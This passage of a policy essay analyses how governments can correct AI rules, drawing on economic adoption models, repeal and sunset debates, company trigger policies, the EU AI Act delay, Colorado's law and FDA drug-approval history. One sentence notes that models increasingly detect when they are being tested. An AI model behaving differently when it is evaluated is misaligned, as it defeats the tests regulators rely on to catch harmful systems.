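| The government ignores learning | 0.20 |
| It learns from use and can withdraw AI | 0.32 |
| It learns from use and cannot withdraw AI | 0.12 |

For the same benefit and damage, a government that can withdraw AI will accept nearly three times as much risk as one that can't. But even when AI can't be withdrawn, a government facing a risk between 0.20 and about 0.23 should let 40 to 50 percent of the economy adopt it purely to learn, although it would reject AI if it ignored learning.

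For these numbers, Gans's January 2024 draft gives limits of 0.46 and 0.27, neither of which follows from the draft's payoffs. The correct limits are 0.32 and 0.23. The mistake does not affect the general argument, and the published version, Gans (2025), also concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

### When the ban is what nobody can undo

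A law can be as hard to undo as a technology. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.4 and the government will learn whether AI is harmful by the second period just by waiting, perhaps because researchers will have finished a reliable set of tests. The government can ban AI for now or allow it immediately.

If it can repeal the ban, it will do so when the tests show that AI is safe, which has a 60 percent chance of happening. A ban that can be repealed is therefore worth *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*, or 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. A permanent ban is worth 0. Allowing AI at once, with the power to withdraw it, loses 1 on average in the first period and gains the same 0.54 in the second, for a total of −0.46. The two bans have the same effect on the day they pass, so the difference of 0.54 is the value of being able to repeal.

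At this level of risk, even the permanent ban is better than immediate adoption, so a legislature should pass the ban even if it doubts that it could repeal it later. At a lower level of risk, the legislature should weigh that doubt when deciding whether to pass the ban.

| Probability of harm | Ban with repeal | Permanent ban | Adopt now, can withdraw | Adopt now, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
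| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | −1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.48 |

When the probability of harm is 25 percent, the ban is the best choice if it is certain to be repealed if AI proves safe, but it is worse than immediate adoption if repeal is impossible. The ban and immediate adoption are equally good when the chance of repeal is about 63 percent. If a legislature thinks repeal has only an even chance, it would do better to allow the technology and watch it, provided it can withdraw the technology later. If it can't, even the permanent ban is better than allowing the technology.

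This partly answers Croy's objection that the losses from corrigibility are unknown. Someone still has to estimate the probability and size of the harm, but legislators who disagree about both can at least see which disagreements would change their decision.

### Does waiting teach anything?

If the government learns nothing between the first period and the second, then with a probability of harm of 0.4 it would never lift its ban, and the power to repeal it would be worth nothing. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, similarly argues that the case for such a pause depends on what people can learn during it.

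The nineteen-day order against Fable 5 was in effect a short ban of this kind, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials learned anything from it.

Gans calls information that people can get without deploying AI "lab learning". If the probability of harm is 25 percent and the government can withdraw AI, a ban beats immediate adoption only if tests during the ban would have more than about a 72 percent chance of exposing a harmful system. If models can tell when they are being tested, as they increasingly can, the tests may well fall short of that threshold.

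*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn simply because time passes without a disaster, which is the opposite of Gans's assumption. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

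Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median figure for existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology. Half of those sectors cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

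If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under their formula, the first sectors should adopt this faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones should adopt it later. They favor going slowly partly because they assume damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and partly because a faster-growing technology has more of its benefits in the distant future, so a few years of delay lose a smaller share of them. The result holds only for large damage. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more.

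These dates are illustrations, not predictions, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the numbers behind them are hugely uncertain. Real adoption has been far quicker. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Companies have reason to move faster than the model recommends because they bear only part of any damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxing every sector's use of the technology at the same rate would slow adoption without changing the order. To change the order, a government could let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait until a set date, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

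Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks that lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as they do in use, but badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI, for example, makes students' work harder to assess, which could demotivate them, but it also gives them new ways to learn, and no short trial will show which effect is larger. Air bags were in between. Laboratory simulations had shown the danger twenty years earlier, but only real crashes showed how often it killed people.

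A small release is a natural compromise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a limited setting, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this does better than a tax because the regulator cannot observe developers' differing beliefs about the risks.

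A small release is more likely to reveal a common harm than a rare one. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. If it affects one in a million, the chance is 0.3 percent. Some harms, such as AI's effect on elections, may not appear until most people use it.

What people learn must also stay true long enough to be useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, finds no general rule in favour of speed or delay. A pilot is worthwhile if it builds abilities that remain useful after the next change of AI model. The same presumably holds for regulators, who gain little from a two-year trial of a system if nobody uses it by the time the trial ends.

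Governments can also reduce *d*, the damage a mistake causes, through resilience measures of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. If *d* falls from 5 to 3, a government that can withdraw AI should accept a probability of harm of up to 0.49 instead of 0.32. It also has less to gain from learning, because the mistake it would avoid does less damage. Gans therefore treats protection against harm and learning through use as partial substitutes.

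He also wants governments to fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that society has another design to switch to when the dominant one proves harmful, just as car makers in 1997 already had a gentler air bag. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and later builders kept to it, although other designs might have been safer.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

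People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. A regulator wants what is best for society but may know less than the company, and it does not know how the company learns or exactly what the company wants.

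Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap rises faster or slower as the regulator learns. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can do as it likes.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. Suppose the regulator would go to level 10 this year and, if no bad news arrives, to level 20 next year. It sets those levels as the caps. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the company has seen private bad news, it may stop at level 6. Because the company is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes it hesitate would have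 made a well-informed regulator hesitate too. Either way, society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's plan.

"Worst case" here refers to what the company might know and want, not to the worst harm the technology might cause. The regulator still weighs that harm by its probability, so a regulator that wrongly thinks a disaster is unlikely will set a high cap, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that mistake.

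The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator may announce a rule and later prefer another, for instance because the company might have changed its behaviour to influence the next rule, or because the regulator might have ruled out the possibility that justified the old one. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee. A regulator could get the same guarantee by combining the same cap with a bonus for reaching it, but it would later want to cancel the bonus because the bonus gives the company a reason to carry on after bad news.

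This result is valuable for error correction because companies cannot plan around a rule they expect the government to drop. The speed limit changes all the time by a fixed method, which combines some of Collingridge's flexibility with some of Postrel's commitment.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

1. Nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once the company has reached it.
2. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale means more of the same.
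3. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator.
4. The company gains and loses when society does, but it gives more weight to the gains or less to the losses.
5. The regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce a strict cap.

The first assumption suits open-weight models better than models that a company can take offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The second assumption is harder to accept, because AI that is safe at one scale may be dangerous at the next, so a good record at one scale is weak evidence of safety at the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo do allow for a harmful technology to become safe as researchers find remedies, which gives a regulator another reason to delay.

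They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them.

*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), explains why the cap has to be strict. In its main model, people learn only by developing the technology, and the best policy is a fixed fee plus a quota on development. The quota guards against "weak optimism", when a company is hopeful enough to continue but society, with the same beliefs, would rather stop.

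Suppose society and the company each gain 1 if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 4, but the company loses only 1. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the company expects to gain 0.4 and continues, while society expects to lose 0.5. A modest tax may not stop the company, and in some versions of the model society's possible losses have no limit. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes with its beliefs, so a better-informed regulator can set a better one. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for building expertise early.

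### What the models leave out

In all these models, the regulator wants what is best for society and can carry out its decisions. A real legislature may fail to repeal a ban that everyone knows is a mistake, and the 63 percent figure shows how much that can matter.

Lobbying can also block the withdrawal of a harmful AI system. Once hospitals and banks depend on a system, they will resist losing it, and its developer will help them. Reversible adoption then becomes irreversible for political reasons. When the probability of harm is 0.25 and people can learn whether a system is harmful only by using it, full adoption has an expected value of 0.43 if the government can always withdraw a harmful system. The expected value is negative if users and developers have more than about a 47 percent chance of blocking a withdrawal.

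Regulators also misread evidence. The ban with a 0.4 probability of harm was worth 0.54, assuming the tests reveal the truth. If the regulator mistakes a safe technology for a harmful one 10 percent of the time, the ban's value falls by about 0.05. If it mistakes a harmful technology for a safe one equally often, the value falls by about 0.14. A regulator that made each mistake about 27 percent of the time would do no better than one that never lifted the ban.

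Gans points out that his model has a single policymaker, whereas in reality countries can learn from each other's experience. Each is therefore tempted to let another go first, so they may experiment too little. But competition also pushes them to adopt AI sooner, because if a rival adopts it anyway and the damage crosses borders, a country that waits gives up the benefit and still suffers part of the harm.

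Gans also sets aside the concentration of economic and political power, because he doubts that either laboratory tests or real-world use would tell policymakers how to handle it. Mistakes that concentrate power may be especially hard to correct, since the people who gain power from them can then stop others from correcting them. Every model here that includes a repeal, a withdrawal or a moving cap depends on someone still being able to use it, which the worst harms might prevent.

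## What makes a rule easy or hard to change once it is law?

How hard it is for a government to change a mistaken rule depends on how many people must agree, what procedure they must follow and who would lose from the change. In 1976 the United States adopted two sets of safety rules, one for genetic engineering and one for industrial chemicals. Officials relaxed the genetic engineering rules several times within six years as evidence came in, but Congress took forty years to fix the chemicals law.

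### What holds a rule in place

A statute is hard to repeal because repeal takes the same votes as enactment. In the US Congress that usually means a majority of the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. So 41 senators can keep a law that everyone else wants to drop. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, lists how long Congress took to amend financial laws despite wide agreement about their flaws. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one auditing requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, eleven years to make modest changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and decades to let ordinary banks back into investment banking.

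An agency can change its own rule without a vote in Congress, but it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the main objections and give reasons. Anyone the change harms can then sue, and courts apply the same test to dropping a rule as to making one. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's decision to abandon a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained why it was abandoning it. Romano gives the later example of a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have let shareholders nominate company directors. The agency worked on the rule for well over a decade, and a court struck it down for weak cost-benefit analysis. Such lawsuits stop agencies from changing rules on a whim, but they also make it risky to correct a rule on incomplete evidence.

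Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may come to defend it, because it then mainly burdens newcomers. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, gives the example of the Bubble Act of 1720, which banned new joint-stock companies unless they had a royal charter. The South Sea Company, whose shares were at the centre of that year's crash, supported the ban because it wanted fewer competitors. The ban lasted until the railway age, when promoters needed to raise huge amounts of capital.

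Legislators also tend to exempt whatever is already in use, because that wins over its owners. The owners then have a reason to defend the exemption.

| Kind of rule | Who must agree to a change | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Exempting the smallest companies from a Sarbanes-Oxley duty | 8 years |
| EU regulation | The Commission, which proposes it, then Parliament and the member governments | Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties | 8 months from proposal |
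| US agency rule | The agency, and the courts if somebody sues | Gentler air bags | Under 3 months from proposal |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts at a standards body | The first harmonised EU standard for the AI Act | 3 years and 5 months from the request |
| Company policy | The company's own leaders | Anthropic's safety policy | No minimum |

These are single cases, and some are unusually quick. NHTSA had broad support for its air-bag amendment, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years on a rule against asbestos. Technical standards can supply the details that a statute leaves out, but the committees that write them have to reach agreement and can be slower than a legislature. A company can change its own policy in days without anyone else's consent, so it can drop a good commitment as quickly as a bad one.

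### Two sets of rules from 1976

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different species (recombinant DNA), because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Scientists debated the risks at Asilomar in California in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments, including any that released altered organisms into the environment, and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory containment.

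Reassuring evidence soon followed. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of these experiments was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. To test an alarming case, NIH scientists put the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected in the first set of tests, reported in 1979. NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, January 1980 and 1982, but in 1982 its advisory committee refused to make the remaining rules voluntary.

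Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in the same year as the guidelines. The maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before production, but about 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without review. To restrict one of them, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no less burdensome measure would deal with that risk. To make a company test a chemical, EPA had to adopt a full rule, and to justify the rule it already needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial.

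EPA announced in 1979 that it would act against asbestos, and ten years later it banned most asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the same power before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The reform removed the requirement to choose the "least burdensome" measure, let EPA order chemical testing without first adopting a rule, and required it to review existing chemicals on a schedule. In March 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

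The legal form explains part of the difference. NIH attached its guidelines to research grants, so its director could revise them after consulting an advisory committee and the public. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to put such rules into a statute. If one had passed, each relaxation might have needed another vote in Congress. EPA worked under a statute that set the burden of proof, which no official could change.

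Biologists also had a reason to gather evidence, and could do it fairly cheaply. The DNA rules stayed strict without new evidence, so a researcher who wanted a lighter rule could run an experiment and take the result to the committee. A chemical company had little to gain from testing an old product, because it could go on selling the product untested. The chemical industry came to support reform after states began to pass their own restrictions and companies decided they preferred a single national rule.

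The recombinant DNA rules are weak evidence that AI rules should start strict and relax later. The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be mostly unfounded, so correcting the rules meant giving scientists what they wanted. If the mice had fallen ill, NIH would have had to tighten the rules against the wishes of the profession that supplied most of its experts. NIH also had no power over companies that took no grants, and the companies that build the largest AI models do not depend on grants.

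### Should laws made in a crisis expire?

Most laws stay in force until legislators vote to end them, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless they vote to keep it. Romano wants such clauses in all financial laws that Congress passes during a crisis. Voters and the press demand action before anyone understands the cause, so legislators adopt proposals already drafted for another purpose. The obstacles to repeal then keep these laws in place. Romano (2025) adds in *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that banking laws passed in a crisis follow a surge of media attention, which encourages legislators to regulate heavily.

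She would have each law expire after five or six years, by which time people should know more about the crisis and about the law's effects. To stop renewal from becoming a formality, the law would state in advance how to judge its success. Independent experts appointed by Congress and the president would then recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the responsible committees failed to act, the full House and Senate would automatically vote on the recommendation.

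John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks expiry dates would help industry. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Banks normally win because they are few and well organised, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome the banks for a while, but once attention fades, industry gets the new law weakened bit by bit. According to Romano, Coffee objects that an expiry date would give industry a chance to capture the review and undo the law.

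The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis partly supports his view. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 and left most of the detail to agencies. Four years later, the agencies had finished 52 percent of the 398 rules it required and missed 45 percent of the deadlines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*. Coffee reports that by 2018 they had still not adopted any of the planned limits on bankers' incentive pay. By then, Congress had raised the threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high, so a real correction may have gone too far because of who was pushing for it.

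Coffee also argues that excessive rules get cut back fairly quickly without a sunset clause. He and Romano cite the same Sarbanes-Oxley auditing duty. He points out that the body overseeing auditors relaxed it for smaller companies in 2006. She counts eight years before Congress exempted the smallest ones, and says the overseers acted mainly because Congress was threatening to act. On capture, she replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby too, and that industry would find it harder to control a public hearing on renewal than an obscure agency procedure. AI safety laws also have organised defenders, but they may not be as well funded or as permanent as the groups Romano has in mind.

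As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 percent of crisis laws are worth keeping, and that without sunsets Congress repeals one in five bad laws and no good ones. The outcome is then wrong for 24 percent of the laws. Now suppose that with sunsets Congress renews nine in ten good laws and lets half of the bad ones lapse. The errors are then 7 percent (good laws lost) plus 15 percent (bad laws kept), or 22 percent, which is only slightly better. If lobbyists can reduce the renewal of good laws to six in ten, the total rises to 43 percent. A sunset therefore needs a review that does reject bad laws and a reliable majority for the good ones. Where losing a safety law could permit a disaster, counting all errors equally makes sunsets look better than they are.

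There is little evidence on how sunset clauses work in practice. Romano reports that 35 state legislatures adopted them for agencies in the late 1970s. The resulting reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked, but they took so much time and money that enthusiasm had faded by 1990. In North Carolina, agency rules expire unless the state reviews them. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank that favours the policy, reported around 2020 that the state had removed 10.4 percent of the rules, sent 28.6 percent back through the adoption process and renewed 61.0 percent automatically. Most rules were therefore renewed without much reassessment, and far fewer were removed than Coffee's argument might suggest.

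*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of the fifty states, found that sunsets reduced the amount of regulation more than any other kind of review. It did not measure whether sunsets removed the right rules. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on whether sunsets work as mixed, and notes that several states repealed or replaced their sunset laws. The mixed results may partly reflect differences between the laws. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, earlier studies lumped together sunsets on agencies, sunsets on individual rules and sunsets led by the executive. Ryan Quandt, a researcher at the institute, has now separated them in a study covering 1963 to 2022.

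### Why reviews by agencies achieve little

A milder remedy is to require agencies to review their rules periodically while the rules stay in force. Every US president since the 1970s has called for this, yet progress has been slow. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, examined the presidential orders and the main statutes and concluded that the slow progress is partly due to who does the reviewing. The government has almost always asked the agency that wrote a rule to review it, one rule at a time, focusing mainly on whether the rule is still relevant and what it costs.

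That arrangement can improve a single rule, but it is poorly suited to what Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener call regulatory learning, which means finding out what works across many rules and agencies. If three agencies each required AI incident reports in a different form, separate reviewers might conclude that each form was affordable and still relevant without learning which one had caught the most problems. Bennear and Wiener therefore recommend institutions that can compare rules across agencies.

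Agencies are also reluctant to find fault with their own work. Bull, in The Regulatory Review, mentions the "Ikea effect", people's tendency to overvalue things they made themselves, and adds that regulators and companies both dislike changing course after they have invested in a rule. He suggests a regulatory budget, which would limit the total burden of an agency's rules so that it has to drop old ones to make room for new ones. But the agency might then drop whichever rule draws the loudest opposition.

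Agencies do revise rules without being ordered to. A study by Wendy Wagner, William West and others traced 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three agencies. Pressure from affected groups was one important reason for the revisions. This pressure helps when those groups know something the agency has missed, but the best-organised complaints probably get the quickest attention.

### Rules that wait for a condition

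A trigger rule imposes a duty only once a condition set in advance is met. For example, a legislature might require stronger security for any AI model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Until a model can do that, the rule requires little of developers beyond testing, and legislators don't have to guess when models will gain this ability. Someone must still define the ability precisely, test for it and decide whether a model has it.

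In *Regulating into Uncertainty* (2020), Justin Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne borrow an example of self-adjusting rules from the economist Israel Kirzner. A city's traffic lights reset their timing each morning to suit the previous day's traffic. The timing is poor at first but improves without anyone making a new decision. Hurwitz and Manne warn that such rules may face legal obstacles in the United States. A court might find a rule arbitrary if the agency openly based it on uncertain evidence, and a rule that changes with events could raise due process objections.

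AI companies have tried trigger rules voluntarily. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, and it promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. The trigger worked at least once, in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard for those protections to exclude theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had learned something about that risk or had found the old standard too hard to meet in time.

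In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument about tests rests on evidence and is a good reason to redesign the trigger for a pause. Competition is a weaker excuse, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and the companies knew in 2023 that they had rivals.

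A trigger in a statute would be harder for a company to weaken just before it took effect, because the company would have to persuade a legislature, but it would also be harder to repair if the test proved useless. California's SB 53 lets companies revise their own frameworks but requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so weak reasons become public.

### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

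The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was due to start imposing duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

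Coffee argued in 2018 that EU rules are hard to undo because no single party or leader controls the EU, so lobbyists cannot succeed by winning over one person. The Omnibus took only about eight months from its publication as a proposal, which Technology's Legal Edge dates to 19 November 2025. This does not quite refute Coffee, because he thought lobbyists could not easily overrule European Commission officials, and the Commission had proposed this change itself.

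Part of the Commission's case rested on solid evidence that anyone can check without relying on industry's word. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. But this evidence shows only that Europe was not ready for the duties. Nobody could know whether the duties worked, because they had never applied.

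The EU also faced a lot of pressure from industry and the US government. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals on data and AI with lobbying papers and finds close matches, many of them on data protection. The two campaign groups estimate that the digital industry spends 151 million euros a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from 113 million in 2023. Verdict (2025) reports that the US government lobbied against the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, and that President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The matches do not prove that lobbying caused the proposals, since officials could see for themselves that the standards were missing.

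The form of the delay also suggests that missing standards were not the only reason for it, since the duties could have been set to start when the standards were ready. The Commission first proposed roughly that, with the present dates as the latest possible start, but Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the EU may face the same choice again in late 2027 if the remaining standards are still unfinished.

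Other parts of the Omnibus had different causes. The EU softened an existing duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, so that they now have to support the development of that understanding. The official text cites the experience of "stakeholders" and data on compliance costs, especially for small firms, and includes less about whether the old duty had improved staff's understanding. The EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, because such systems had spread since the original law. This is a fairly clear case of evidence leading to a stricter rule, and the change took the same eight months.

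The delay also has an effect that a later vote may not easily reverse. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have sixteen more months to sell systems that will escape the duties, much as old chemicals did after 1976. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the EU has postponed the effects of its mistake without correcting it.

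### Colorado delays and revises its act

Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024. It required companies that made or used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, starting February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. An attempt to do so failed in the spring of 2025. That August, in a special session called mainly to close a budget gap, technology companies and consumer groups could not agree on a new text, so legislators only postponed the start to June 30, 2026. They later revised the law.

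Colorado legislators voted for the delay before any company had to comply, so they had no record of what the law cost or whether it prevented any discrimination. They had forecasts, many from businesses that would bear the cost. Those forecasts may have been right, and the governor had had doubts since the day he signed the law. But the people whom a biased hiring system would have turned down could not speak up in the same way, because they did not yet know who they were. Unlike the EU, Colorado was not waiting for a technical standard. Its new date fell shortly after the 2026 legislative session, so the two sides could bargain again, but still without seeing how the law worked in practice.

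## Does licensing lock in early mistakes?

Licensing requires approval first, so a product stays off the market if the authority does nothing. American drug and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. Their records suggest that licensing tends to lock in wrong refusals more than wrong approvals. How badly it locks in mistakes depends a good deal on details such as deadlines, published reasons and the right to appeal. Licensing also produces evidence that nobody would otherwise pay for.

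### How approval before release works

The usual model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the FDA's method as required testing and a veto that depends on the results. A company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people, first in small trials for basic toxicity and then in larger ones that measure whether the drug is safe and works in patients. It sends the results in a massive dossier to the agency, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency can demand more studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

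The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company left alone would stop testing once it had convinced itself, but a regulator with a stricter standard makes it continue. Most of a drug company's profit comes from its newest products, so it also wants the agency to trust it when it next applies. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell point out that the experiments are the main cost of such a system and that the agency's decision costs little.

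Wrongly prohibiting a product is a harder mistake to see than wrongly permitting one, and licensing widens the gap. People use a product that was wrongly approved, and their use produces evidence that can correct the mistake, but a wrong refusal produces almost no such evidence.

Suppose a safe product gives society 1 unit of benefit and a harmful one does 4 units of harm. Society is better off approving a product if its chance of harm is below 20 percent. But suppose the official who decides feels the full blame for any harm and only a quarter of the loss from a wrong refusal. The official's limit falls to 0.25 / 4.25, or about 6 percent. Products with a chance of harm between 6 and 20 percent stay off the market, and since nobody uses them, the official gets no later evidence that the limit is too low.

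### What drug approval cost and what it taught

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could remove a bad drug from the market, but for most medicines it could not stop one from going on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

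In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day period after which the drug would have been approved automatically. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, by most estimates in more than 10,000 children. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which ended automatic approval. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked.

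Requiring companies to prove that their drugs work taught doctors a great deal. The FDA applied the new standard to medicines it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, with panels of outside scientists reviewing the evidence. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for decades without noticing, because most patients recover or decline for reasons unrelated to the drug. By contrast, makers of dietary supplements do not have to prove that their products work, and few of them pay for large trials. A company has little reason to run an expensive study that might show its product doesn't work unless it can't sell the product otherwise.

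In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new medicines were on sale only in Britain as only in the United States. People came to call this gap the "drug lag".

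Some of the fall had other causes. It began before 1962, and the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research also dropped in Britain during the 1960s, roughly threefold compared with sixfold in the United States. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have been ineffective. The harm from delaying the others is hard to estimate, as Wardell's best-known example shows. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug known as a beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA was probably right about practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and was withdrawn from general use by its maker in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was probably right about the harm of delaying beta blockers, since later trials confirmed that others of this type save lives after a heart attack.

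AIDS patients changed the politics of drug approval in the late 1980s because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. They demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. About 64 percent of the new drugs that both American and European regulators approved between 2001 and 2010 were approved first in the United States.

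The lag was corrected, but only thirty years after the amendments and about twenty years after critics had measured it. It helped that the people harmed by the delays had come to recognize, as a group, what they were losing.

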